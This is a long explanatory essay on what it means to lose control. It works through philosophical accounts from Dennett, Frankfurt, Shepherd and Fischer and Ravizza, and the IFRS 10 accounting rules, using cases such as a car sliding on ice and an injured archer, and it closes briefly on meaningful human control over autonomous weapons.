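# Losing control when the conditions for control fail

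## What it means to lose control

Loss of control is the change from having control of something to having less or none. A driver whose car begins to slide on ice loses control in about a second. While the road was dry, the car turned when the driver turned the wheel and slowed when the driver pressed the brake. Once the front tyres lose their grip on the ice, the car keeps going straight even when the driver turns the wheel.

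People talk about "losing control" when a parent company no longer controls a subsidiary, when someone is drunk, when a government faces a riot and, increasingly, when the subject is artificial intelligence (AI). What they mean depends on what control is, and philosophers, engineers and accountants define it differently. People often use the phrase without asking which definition applies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss the loss of control to AI at length do not first establish what control is.

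In the sliding car, the driver is the controller, meaning the person, group or device that has control. The driver has lost control of the car's speed and direction but still controls the steering wheel. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a two-part test for the mental states behind an action: the person would not have acted without the intention, and with it they would also have acted in other, similar circumstances. The intention to go left still meets both parts for the movement of the driver's hands, but neither for the car's path, because the car goes straight on whatever the driver intends.

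Control also has a range, meaning the results the controller can bring about and the conditions in which they can do so. On dry asphalt the driver could pick either lane and stop before the next junction, without controlling the slope, the wind or the weather. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler takes from Daniel Dennett the point that controlling a thing does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer who judges the wind correctly can use it to bend in a free kick. Similarly, being on ice is not in itself a loss of control, since a rally driver on studded tyres can manage a car there.

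A driver who loses control of a car still causes things to happen. Dennett (2019) separates causation from control using the contrast between remote control and ballistic trajectories. An archer causes the arrow to land where it does but cannot correct its course after release, whereas the pilot of a model aeroplane can keep correcting its course until it lands. A car in a full slide is more like the arrow. The speed and line the driver chose a moment ago largely determine where it ends up, and nothing the driver does now makes much difference.

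In most slides, the driver loses only some control. The brakes may still take off some speed while the steering does nothing, or the steering may respond late and imprecisely. Control therefore comes in degrees, which vary with how reliably the controller gets the result, how finely they can adjust it, and how much of the thing's behaviour they govern. Chin and colleagues stress that control also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. If a delivery van slides and the company sends a second van for the parcels, the driver has lost control of the vehicle but the company still controls its deliveries.

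### The argument from a failed condition

Any account that says what control requires also implies when control is absent. Add some history and the result is an argument for loss:

1. A controls X only if certain conditions all hold.
2. At an earlier time they all held, and A controlled X.
3. Now one of them does not hold.
4. So A does not now control X, and has lost control of it since the earlier time.

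The second premise has two halves because a set of necessary conditions can hold in full while control is missing. A necessary condition is one without which there is no control. Working steering and gripping tyres are both necessary for directing a car, for example, but both can be present when the driver has fainted. The earlier conditions therefore prove that A was in control only if they were jointly sufficient, meaning that together they guaranteed control. Otherwise, separate evidence of A's earlier control is needed, such as the driver having taken ten kilometres of bends without trouble.

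Accountants routinely use this argument to decide whether a parent company has lost control of a subsidiary. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought into EU law International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10), the rule on when one company must include another in its accounts. In the wording in force in January 2020, an investor controls a company "if and only if" it has power over the company, exposure or rights to variable returns from it, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. "If and only if" makes each element necessary and the three together sufficient, so both halves of the second premise follow from the definition. The investor must reassess whether it has control when circumstances indicate that any element has changed. If it has lost control, the parent removes the former subsidiary's assets and liabilities from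 its balance sheet, records any remaining stake at its fair value on the date it lost control, and recognises a gain or loss.

If a condition is sufficient for control but not necessary, its failure does not show that control has been lost. In the simplest case, IFRS 10 treats an investor with a majority of the votes as controlling the company. If the investor's holding falls from 60 to 45 per cent, it may still control the company through a contract or a right to appoint the key managers. The standard even has a rule for parents whose stake changes while their control does not. Inferring a loss of control from the loss of the majority alone is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. Similarly, two hands on the wheel are enough to steer a sound car on a dry road, but a driver who takes one hand off can still steer it.

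Tyre grip varies by degree, and an account of losing control can treat this in two ways. It can set a minimum, so that a driver loses control when grip falls below it, and a drop that stays above it only reduces the margin. Or it can set no minimum and treat less grip as less control, other things being equal. Often they are not equal, as when a driver slows down on ice. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed and inversely proportional to grip, so if ice gives a seventh of the grip of dry asphalt, a car at 50 km/h needs seven times the distance to stop. Slowing to about 19 km/h restores the original distance. The driver loses time and some of the range of control, but can still stop where they could before. With no grip at all, no choice of speed would help. A condition for control is necessary, rather than merely useful, when no such adjustment can make up for its absence.

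When a condition for control comes in degrees and is no longer fully met, we can usually conclude only that some control has been lost, not that all of it has. Chin and colleagues likewise conclude that when one of their conditions fails, some control is lost, at least to a certain extent. If the minimum level needed for control is vague, so is the time at which control was lost, though we can still sometimes rule out most of the period in question.

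### Absence, surrender, transfer and mistakes

A passenger in the sliding car has not lost control of it, because the passenger never had control. This is absence, and the argument fails here at its second premise. Chin and colleagues give the example of the sunrise. People want it and reliably get it, but it comes whatever they do, so humanity does not control it and could not lose control of it. People disagree about whether humanity ever controlled the larger things it now fears losing control of, including technology.

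Surrender is ending one's own control by choice. Wheeler points out that this can be rational, as when tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves and leave the result to practical randomness. Transfer moves control from one party to another, with consent (a driver swaps seats with a passenger) or without it (a carjacker takes the wheel). It can also happen automatically. In one IFRS 10 example, an asset manager runs a portfolio until defaults reach a set proportion of its value, after which a trustee runs it on the instructions of the investor who holds the debt.

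When the car slides, the driver loses control and nobody gains it, so control can be lost without being transferred. Strictly speaking, surrender and transfer are also losses for the party that gives control up, because that party had control and no longer does. IFRS 10 uses the phrase "loses control" for a parent company and makes no exception for one that sold its shares willingly. In everyday speech, people mostly reserve "lost" for changes that the controller did not choose. The argument from a failed condition shows that control ended, but to find out which kind of change took place, one has to look separately at how the condition came to fail.

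Handing over a task is a different case. Someone who gives a taxi driver an address gives up the steering but keeps control of the destination. tsvibt (2022), writing on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. Similarly, under IFRS 10, an agent who exercises decision rights delegated by someone else does not control the company. Accounts also differ on how loosely someone can control a delegate before delegation becomes a transfer of control.

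Finally, a controller can have control and get a bad result. A driver who takes the wrong exit has made a mistake, but the car went where they steered it. For Chin and colleagues, someone with a plausible goal and a system likely to achieve it is in control even if the goal is missed. The accounting rule likewise allows an investor's returns to be entirely negative, so the parent of a firm that only loses money still controls it. Power also counts before anyone uses it, so inaction is not evidence that control has been lost.

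A mistake and a loss of control can overlap. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver of sound mind who meets an icy road, keeps to full legal speed and crashes. They class this as a failure of decision-making, and since a failed condition means some lost control, on their account the driver starts losing control before the tyres slip. A more ordinary description is that the driver made a mistake while in control and lost control afterwards because of it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish direct from indirect control. A drunk person may lack direct control over what they do but still have indirect control, because they could have prevented it earlier, while sober. The truck driver is in the same position, and losing control does not excuse someone who could have avoided losing it.

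"We lost control of it" also differs from "it is out of control". The first implies that someone used to control the thing and no longer does. The second may describe only how the thing behaves. When Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write of nightmares about machines and organisations out of control, their examples are the cyborg assassin of *The Terminator* and the surveillance of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which frighten people because of what they do, whoever may once have been in charge. A wildfire started by lightning is out of control from its first hour, although nobody has lost control of it. Conversely, if a thief drives a stolen car carefully, the owner has lost control of the car, but it is not out of control.

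### Four tests

An account of control may look sensible until we try to use it to determine when control ends. The following tests apply accounts of control to that question. The tests are this report's own, and no author discussed here proposes them as a set.

1. The account must say that control existed before. If it cannot tell the driver from the passenger, it describes absence.
2. It must date the loss plausibly. For the sliding car that means somewhere around the moment when the tyres let go, and not when the driver bought the car or when it hit the tree.
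3. It must explain the loss by the condition that failed. If the driver's insurance ran out in the same second, the insurance is not why the wheel stopped working.
4. It must not count ordinary failure or bad luck as loss. Missing a turn is a failure, and a branch falling on the roof is bad luck.

Two crude accounts of control each fail at least one of the tests. If control were simply causation, the sliding driver would never have lost it, because their speed and steering still help to cause the car's path. On this account there is no moment when the driver lost control, so it fails the second test. If control were simply getting what one wants, every driver who took a wrong exit would have lost control, so this account fails the fourth test. It also fails the first, because anyone who wanted the sun to rise would control the sunrise.

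The tests rely on ordinary judgement, which can be wrong, so an odd date for the loss of control does not by itself refute an account. But an account that places the truck driver's loss of control at the decision to keep up speed needs a reason to count that decision as a loss of control rather than a mistake.

The conditions for control tested here come from five accounts. The first treats control as a power that a person has when their intentions make the difference to what happens. Fischer and Ravizza tie control to acting from a mechanism of one's own that responds suitably to reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks look for a control gap in machines and organisations, which exists when the causal control such an agent exercises falls short of the moral control it should possess or emulate. Cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, treats control as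 a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues build on that loop and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

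## Control as the power to bring about what one intends

A driver on ice still intends to go left, but the intention no longer affects where the car goes. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett says that A controls B if and only if A can put B into any state in B's normal range that A wants. Gentry, in *Extended Control Systems*, reads "wants" as covering any goal that a system works to bring about. On that reading, a camera's autofocus controls the lens, and the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on.

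The definition combines a want, a normal range and a causal power, and each can fail without the others. In the ice example, the causal power fails. Dennett adds that if A wants B in a state that B could be in, but has no way to put it there, A lacks control of B to that extent. A can therefore lose control of B one state at a time. For example, a driver whose car will no longer go into reverse has lost control only of its backward movement.

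Limiting the definition to the normal range means that a driver does not lose control of a car merely because it cannot fly. But it is unclear what counts as normal once something breaks. Suppose the gearbox jams in second gear. If the normal range is what cars of that model can do, the driver has lost control of most of the car's speeds. If it is what this car can do now, the driver can still reach every speed in the range and has lost no control. To count the damage as a loss of control, we have to use the range the car had before the gearbox jammed.

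Read literally, Dennett's definition has trouble with a driver who faints, because a driver who wants nothing has no unmet wants. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, avoids this problem by splitting the definition into two conditions. The agent must have intentions about the thing's state, and must be able to cause that state. The fainting driver does not meet the first condition. A driver who is sliding towards a ditch and decides that it is a fine place to end up gets what they want, but still lacks control, because they could not have stayed on the road if they had wanted to.

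Under Dennett's definition, the driver has control and the passenger does not, and the driver loses it at about the time the tyres lose their grip. The definition leaves open how reliable the power has to be. A beginner at darts can hit the bullseye in the sense that they sometimes do, but it is unclear whether that is enough for control.

### Control without interference

A controller can have this power without using it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with the speed and direction and doesn't adjust either. Frankfurt holds that the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to step in and could do so fairly effectively.

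Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when something is ready to correct it against interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the correction. A body keeps its temperature steady in this way too, but through a mechanism that we would not identify with the person. An action needs the person's own guidance. Fischer and Ravizza's related notion of guidance control adds a requirement about reasons.

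The coasting driver can lose control by falling asleep, and so no longer being ready to step in, or through brake failure, which leaves the driver unable to step in effectively. In both cases the car may follow the same path for a while, and the driver may not notice that the brakes have failed.

Alfred Mele objected in 1997 that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's movement without some desire or intention about it, and that it is natural to think this state causes the coasting. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that Mele shows only that the driver might intend to coast, when he needs to show that the driver must. The driver may just intend to get home, and having no intention to avoid coasting is different from intending to coast. Di Nucci also cites Carolina Sartorio's view of omissions, on which a bystander who lets a child drown fails to jump in because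 they never formed the intention to jump, even if they also intended not to.

The dispute affects when a daydreaming driver loses control. If control requires an intention about the coasting, the driver may lose it as soon as their mind wanders from the car's speed. If the intention to get home is enough, the driver keeps control as long as they would notice trouble and react. The second answer fits experienced drivers better, since they often pay little attention to their speed.

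### How often the plan works

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, offers a way to measure how reliable someone's control is. He starts from a plan-state, his term for an intention or a similar mental state. It represents something as to be done, helps move the person towards it, and belongs to the person rather than to a part of them, such as the early visual system. A plan can contain steps and their order as well as a goal. Shepherd borrows an example from Myles Brand in which two people follow the same cake recipe, one to have a cake and the other to test the recipe. They do the same things but have different plans, and so different standards of success.

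A person can succeed at a plan without having control. Shepherd's example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. His intention did help to cause the home run. But if the ball had come in one mile per hour faster, or an inch higher, he would probably have missed. Shepherd therefore asks how often the person would succeed if we kept the plan the same and varied the circumstances. For a chosen standard of success, the degree of control is a fraction:

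control = circumstances in which the person meets the standard ÷ all the circumstances in the set

The set of circumstances must be well selected, and the plan must play a causal role in what the person does in each of them. In Shepherd's example, a darts player called Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it in 11, lands within an inch of it in 46 and lands within five inches in 82. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close counts as success.

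Shepherd compares people with different plans by holding only their goal constant. Bill, a professional darts player, and Torrey, who plays for fun, both want to hit a triple-twenty. Bill has more control partly because he has more and subtler plans for hitting it.

A well-selected set of circumstances is large enough that adding more would barely change the result. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him a score of 0.5, from which we could learn almost nothing about his batting. Whoever selects the set must also state what stays fixed and what varies, and sometimes by how much.

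The fraction measures control, but something about the person has to explain the successes, and Shepherd identifies control itself with whatever set of causal properties produces them. A run of bad results is therefore evidence of lost control, while the loss itself is a change in those properties.

### An archer before and after an injury

Suppose an archer would hit the target in 90 of 100 circumstances. Half are at short range and half at long range. She then injures her shoulder and can no longer draw the bow fully, so she would now hit it in 40.

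| Circumstances | Hits before | Hits after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at short range | 49 | 38 |
| 50 at long range | 41 | 2 |
| All 100 | 90 | 40 |

Her control over the whole set fell from 0.9 to 0.4. It fell from 0.98 to 0.76 at short range and from 0.82 to 0.04 at long range. If we say that an archer has control when she hits at least half the time, she has lost it over the whole set and at long range, but kept it at short range. If the set had 80 short-range circumstances and 20 long-range ones, with the same hit rates at each range, her overall score would fall from about 0.95 to about 0.62, and she would keep control over the whole set.

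One shot cannot settle whether the archer was healthy or injured. Suppose someone sees her shoot once, in a circumstance picked at random from the hundred, and thinks it equally likely that she shot before or after the injury. A hit would raise the probability that she was healthy to only 69 per cent, because the injured archer also hits fairly often. A miss would make it 86 per cent likely that she was injured. Five hits in five randomly picked circumstances would make it 98 per cent likely that she was healthy.

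The healthy archer has control even when she misses. Her score of 0.9 already includes ten misses in a hundred shots, and she doesn't lose control when one of them occurs, just as a driver doesn't lose control of the car by taking the wrong exit.

### Reaching the goal by the right route

Even a good archer can hit the target by a fluke. Philosophers speak of deviant causation when an intention causes the intended result, but in the wrong way. In one of Mele's cases, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. In a case from Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

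As Di Nucci points out, such cases are convincing because the person lacks control. He concludes that philosophers should stop trying to define action by its mental causes and start from Frankfurt's guidance. Shepherd keeps the mental causes and uses his measure to say what the right route is. A person exercises control in a particular case when four things are true:

1. What they do matches the plan, or part of it, to some degree.
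2. That degree of match is within the person's normal range in circumstances like these.
3. The causal route they took leads to that degree of match often enough when they take it.
4. The plan is among the causes of what they do.

The philosopher with the glass fails the third condition, at least if shaking hands seldom knock over the glass he has in mind.

For a single event, the set of circumstances has to start from the actual circumstances. Shepherd imagines a man, Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. He usually does badly when anxious and well when rested, so we would judge the same success in opposite ways depending on which of these facts we used to choose the set. Shepherd builds a set that includes both facts, along with everything else that matters, and then varies the circumstances from there.

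Shepherd illustrates a very easy success with an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce completely random movements. The angel intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the intention causes the fall in the right way, since every route available to the angel reliably works. The angel fares worse under Dennett's definition, because it could not have stayed on the pin if it had wanted to.

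The same difference appears if a car's steering jams in the straight-ahead position on a long straight road. By Dennett's definition, the driver loses control of the car's direction at once. On Shepherd's account, the driver keeps control relative to the plan of driving straight on, but loses it relative to any plan that includes a turn. John Bishop, another philosopher of action, holds that control requires that a different intention would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. Shepherd thinks this is too strict for the exercise of control over a single plan, but he agrees that someone who can carry out only their present plan has little control over their behaviour. It is therefore better to assess a loss of control in the ordinary sense by measuring control across several plans.

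The injured archer rarely succeeds at long range, where she hits 2 times in 50. Shepherd discusses a case with the same rate. He would first ask whether the hits came about differently from the misses. If a strong tailwind carried the two arrows that hit, we should put shots with a tailwind in a separate set. If nothing relevant was different, the hits and misses all came about in the right way, and the archer did what she could to give herself a chance but needed luck to hit.

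In Shepherd's example of strange success, a basketball player's shots keep bouncing several times on the rim before they drop in. If this happens repeatedly, he counts it as control, however odd it looks. The observers' expectations may be wrong, or the route may work here even though it would not work elsewhere.

### Who chooses the circumstances

If the score depends on the set, someone with an interest in the outcome could choose a set that gives the answer they want. Shepherd accepts that the choice depends partly on what the person choosing wants to find out. He also rejects the idea that the scores approximate one basic level of control. A person might score 0.8 in one set, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third. Shepherd would keep all three scores, because averaging them could hide why they differ. In some cases there may be no overall answer to who has more control.

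Once we have fixed the set and the standard of success, the archer's score is a fact about her, not a matter of opinion. A coach preparing her for a long-range tournament and a doctor deciding whether she can shoot indoors can properly use different rows of the table. But a claim that she has lost control has to compare her scores before and after the injury in the same row. Comparing her long-range score before the injury with her short-range score afterwards gives 0.82 and 0.76, which nearly hides the injury's effect. Comparing her short-range score before with her long-range score afterwards gives 0.98 and 0.04, which exaggerates it.

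### Whether a harder world is a loss of control

The archer's score can also fall when nothing about her has changed. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 circumstances have a strong wind, and that before her injury she hits in 76 of the 80 calm ones and 14 of the 20 windy ones. She then joins a club on a headland, where 80 circumstances in every 100 are windy. At the same rates, she will hit in 19 of the 20 calm ones and 56 of the 80 windy ones, so her score falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

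Shepherd allows that control varies with the environment. Basketball is harder outdoors in the wind, and some tennis players are much worse on clay, although he thinks clay is different rather than more difficult. On his account, the archer has less control on the headland than at her old club, but her control in the old circumstances is the same as before. He also leaves room for the view that control is intrinsic to a person, even though we cannot describe it without mentioning their circumstances, and on that view she did not lose any control by moving.

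The sliding driver is in the same position. They keep all their skill on the ice and would steer as well as ever on a dry road. If the set covers a whole winter of driving, their score barely changes when the car reaches the ice. To identify when the driver loses control, we have to base the set on their actual circumstances from moment to moment, including the car's speed and the road surface. The score then drops sharply at about the time the tyres lose their grip.

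This also lets us distinguish lost control from bad luck. A gust that blows one arrow off course is bad luck, because the set already includes gusts and her score allows for them. If wind becomes regular where she shoots, the set itself has changed and she has less control there. The distinction is only as clear as the choice of set, and a rare event that nobody thought to include could count as either.

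### Knowing how to use the power

Someone may have the means to control a device without knowing how to use them. The training card on meaningful human control takes this objection from Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). If a device has an unlabelled off switch, a user who does not know what the switch is does not control the device, although someone who knew could. The card also describes an unmarked dial that turns something left or right without showing how far, which might give the user "bare control" but probably not meaningful control.

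Dennett's definition leaves it unclear whether the uninformed user "can" turn the device off. They could reach the switch, but they could not reliably choose to press it for that purpose. Shepherd's measure deals with most such cases without a separate condition. A user who has to guess will fail in most circumstances in which they intend to turn the device off, so their ignorance results in a low score.

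Shepherd discusses a related example from Seth Shabo. Tom can pick the ticket on the left, which happens to be the winner, but it does not follow that it is up to Tom whether he picks the winner. Shepherd agrees, and says his account covers the point because it measures control relative to the plan's content. He does not adopt Shabo's further requirements about knowledge. On his account, someone who always presses the red button out of superstition, and always finds that it works, could therefore have a high degree of control without knowing why the button works.

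A controller may also need up-to-date information. As Dennett points out, a drone pilot on the ground depends on feedback about what each push of the joystick has done. If the video feed fails, the pilot's commands may still reach the drone, but fewer of them will be the right ones. People can lose control just because their knowledge changes. Someone who forgets the combination of their safe can no longer open it, although the safe and their fingers work as before.

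### Describing a partial loss

The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes several ways control can vary. It can be more or less direct. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address, for example, has indirect control. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when tired, while a weaker driver's control depends on good conditions. In these terms, the injured archer has lost more robustness than short-range accuracy.

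Someone can lose direct control without losing much control overall. Shepherd thinks how much control someone has often matters more than how many steps it takes, although extra steps give a plan more chances to go wrong. If a plan has three independent steps that each work nine times in ten, the whole plan works about 73 per cent of the time. Direct control can be unreliable too. In another of Mele's cases, someone has direct but not complete control over pressing a key, because the key sometimes fails to go down however hard they press.

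Nyholm also lists aspects of control that different people can have to different degrees. They include whether the thing being controlled follows the controller's wishes, how well the controller understands and monitors it, how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. The driver on ice still understands the car and can watch where it is going, but can hardly steer or stop it. A drone pilot whose video feed has died has working controls but no way to monitor the result.

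None of this measures whether someone's intentions are under their own control. A person who hands their money to an armed robber does what they intend, and would succeed nearly every time. Shepherd says they lack voluntary control, which requires that nobody is compelling them and that nothing, such as a phobia, stops them from forming the relevant plans. He does not define compulsion, and he places no other restrictions on how a person comes to have a plan. If a hypnotist implanted the archer's intention to shoot, and she still hit the target in 90 circumstances out of 100, her score for shooting would not change. To detect a loss of control in this case, we would have to measure her control over forming the intention, which Shepherd's account also permits.

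## Control as responsiveness to reasons

The origin of the hypnotised archer's intention makes no difference to her score, but it does matter on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that people need guidance control to be morally responsible for what they do. Someone has guidance control of an action when it comes from their own mechanism and that mechanism responds suitably to reasons.

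A mechanism is the process that leads to an action, such as deliberation, habit or panic. Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism rather than the person because one person can act from several. Someone may choose a mortgage after careful thought and, on the same day, refuse to board an aeroplane out of terror. *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the book's third chapter, tightens a first version of the account, which required only that the mechanism be weakly responsive to reasons. Under that version, someone could count as responsible even if only a bizarre reason would change their behaviour.

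### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the stricter version by dividing responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is turning them into choices and behaviour. They illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 but would presumably have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If the same buyer would see nothing wrong with paying $6 million, the buyer is receptive to some reasons, but in a way that nobody could make sense of.

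Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the situations in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise must form an understandable pattern. Some of these reasons must be moral. The pattern can have gaps, since everyone makes mistakes.

Fischer and Ravizza require much less of reactivity. There need only be one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They think one is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

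The mechanism must also be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that people own a mechanism when they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see, based on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. For example, someone who knowingly tosses a coin to settle an important matter cannot blame the coin for the result.

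For events beyond the person's body, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the event depend on what the person does. This condition fails on ice. The driver still sees the ditch as a reason to steer left, and steers left for that reason, but the car's path no longer depends on the steering. On this account, the driver therefore loses control at about the time the tyres lose their grip, which is the right result.

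### The driving-school car

Fischer and Ravizza's best-known example is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The learner wants to turn right and steers the car to the right. The instructor also wants the car to turn right, and would have turned it right himself if she had begun to do anything else, but he never touches his controls. The learner has guidance control of the turn, but she lacks regulative control, which is guidance control together with the power to do otherwise. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) describes her as being in control *of* the turn without having control *over* it.

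The learner would lose guidance control if the instructor took the wheel, but his readiness to take it does not affect her control. When Fischer and Ravizza ask how she would respond to other reasons, they hold the actual mechanism fixed. If a child had been standing in the road on the right, she would have seen a reason to go left and steered left, and the car would have gone left had the instructor not interfered. They set aside his interference because it would have been a different mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the imagined situations only reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism, so the person need not be able to bring them about.

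Dennett's definition gives a different result, because the learner cannot make the car go left even if she wants to. Suppose the instructor decides halfway through a lesson to permit only right turns. The learner may never find out, but she loses some control at that moment by Dennett's definition and by the standard of regulative control, while her guidance control is unaffected.

Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. In his example, a neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones's brain activity shows that he is about to choose to vote for Bush, the device will make him choose Gore. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore without the device intervening. Fischer concludes that Jones is responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted for anyone else.

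Some critics reply that Jones still had an alternative, because his brain could have shown the other pattern. Fischer finds this involuntary "flicker of freedom" too slight to matter. If the other pattern had appeared, Jones would not have voted freely, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for his actual vote.

Keith Wyma defends the need for alternatives with a memory of learning to ride a bicycle at four. His father ran alongside with his arms around him. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled so badly that his father had to steady him, and then the ride would not have been his own achievement. He infers that people are responsible for something only if they could have done something else that would have relieved them of responsibility. Fischer answers that Jones could have escaped responsibility only by accident, since he would not have set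 off the device voluntarily. This answer works better for Jones than for a child on a bicycle, who could wobble on purpose.

### How people lose guidance control

People can lose guidance control because a mechanism deteriorates or because a different one takes over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list strong drugs, brain lesions, phobias, addiction, direct manipulation of the brain and coercive threats among the things that can bypass a person's mechanism or leave it too unresponsive to reasons. In their example, an agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. The agoraphobic is receptive to the reason to help and agrees that they ought to, but the phobia stops them from going outside.

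Intoxication can impair either ability. A drunk guest may fail to notice that his jokes are upsetting someone, or he may notice and carry on. Since his receptivity declines gradually as he drinks, there may be no particular glass at which he loses control.

A threat can compel someone without making them unresponsive to reasons. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint would keep it if the gun were obviously a toy, so the mechanism behind the clerk's action is still responding to reasons. On this account, the clerk has guidance control of the handover and is not to blame because there was an excellent reason to hand over the money. If the clerk had panicked and would have handed the money to anyone who shouted, the clerk would have lacked guidance control.

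Manipulation can leave a person responsive to reasons, so control also requires ownership of the mechanism that produces the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention brainwashing, indoctrination and subliminal persuasion, in which people may act from a responsive mechanism that they have reason not to regard as their own. The hypnotised archer could be such a case. She might stop shooting if a child ran in front of the target, even though the mechanism behind her intention would not be her own.

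It is less clear when manipulation removes ownership. The philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a man, Plum, whom others manipulate into committing a crime. In one version they interfere with him directly, and in another they design him at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that Plum is responsible only in the second version, and uses the ownership condition to explain why direct interference excuses him. The designed Plum could have had guidance control all his adult life, so he need not have lost it at any point.

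On this account, making a mistake usually does not mean losing control. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver who keeps driving at the speed limit on an icy road. He still has guidance control of that decision if, using the same way of deciding, he would have recognised the danger in a suitable range of other situations, such as after seeing a warning sign.

Todd and Tognazzini found a case in which this tolerance for mistakes causes a problem. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that yours is. If his pattern of receptivity is still understandable, he has guidance control when he slaps you, even though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the pattern is not understandable, he lacks guidance control even when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he recognises as a reason not to.

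Todd and Tognazzini consider making receptivity all of a piece too, so that someone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, but that would rule out local blindness. A more modest repair limits this to reasons of the same type, but the problem returns with a Tony who is blind to pain in general. They also suggest requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually exists. Someone who develops a blind spot would then lose control only of the actions it affects. But the more narrowly we define the reason, the more often ordinary oversights will look like losses of control.

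### Blame after control has gone

Philosophers explain why a drunk driver may still deserve blame for a crash by tracing responsibility back to an earlier time. When the driver began drinking, they had guidance control and knew that they would be driving home and that driving drunk could cause an accident. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea instead, responsibility for the same incapacity at the wheel would trace back to that person.

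A drunk driver's responsibility for drinking doesn't restore the guidance control they lost before the crash. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice also depends on what the person could have foreseen when they made it, so it works well for someone who drinks knowing they may drive, but less well for someone whose drinking problem began at fourteen.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In an emergency, the system may prevent the pilot from doing what they ought to do. The pilot may still be responsible if they failed to check beforehand whether the system would let them do their job. If they did check, or reasonably relied on inspectors, responsibility may trace back to a mechanic or a designer.

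### Addiction as a test

Many people with addictions respond to incentives, although addiction is often described as a loss of control over drug use and appears on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's list of conditions that undermine responsiveness. The neuroscientist Carl Hart and colleagues (2000) offered regular users of smoked cocaine staying on a hospital research ward repeated choices between a dose of the drug and a $5 alternative, either cash or a shopping voucher. The users tended to take large doses but turned down small ones more often, and they gave up the drug more often for cash than for vouchers. *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that when Hart raised the alternative to $20, every crack and methamphetamine user he tested took the money.

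If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, a user who refuses even one dose for $20 shows that their mechanism can also react to the harm to their health or family. If they also recognise those reasons, they have guidance control whenever they take the drug by the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza would then have to reject the ordinary description of these users as having lost control.

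Mele's objection to weak reactivity makes this hard to accept. He imagines an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding in the church next door, but who would leave if the house were on fire. His response to fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the fire would set off a different mechanism. Likewise, the mechanism behind a user's craving at home might differ from the one behind choosing cash on a hospital ward. But if every response that suggests control is attributed to a different mechanism, no experiment could count against a claim that someone had lost control. As Todd and Tognazzini note, Fischer has since argued that the theory could keep its core without the claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. A stricter version could require reactions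 to a range of reasons, as the account already does for receptivity.

The cocaine experiment also does not show whether users can carry out a decision to quit, because the participants were choosing between one dose and one payment, not trying to abstain for good. Suppose someone who wants to quit has ten opportunities to use a drug each day and resists each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. They will get through a day without using about 35 per cent of the time, but through a week only about once in 1,600 attempts. They respond well to reasons on each occasion but have very little control over whether they quit. To detect this lack of control, we need to look at longer plans as well as single choices, which Shepherd's measure allows.

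### From people to machines

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It refers to the control humans need over an autonomous system to remain answerable for what it does. Campaigners and governments adopted the phrase partly because a person "in the loop" can have very little control. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in every attack but may not know what they are attacking.

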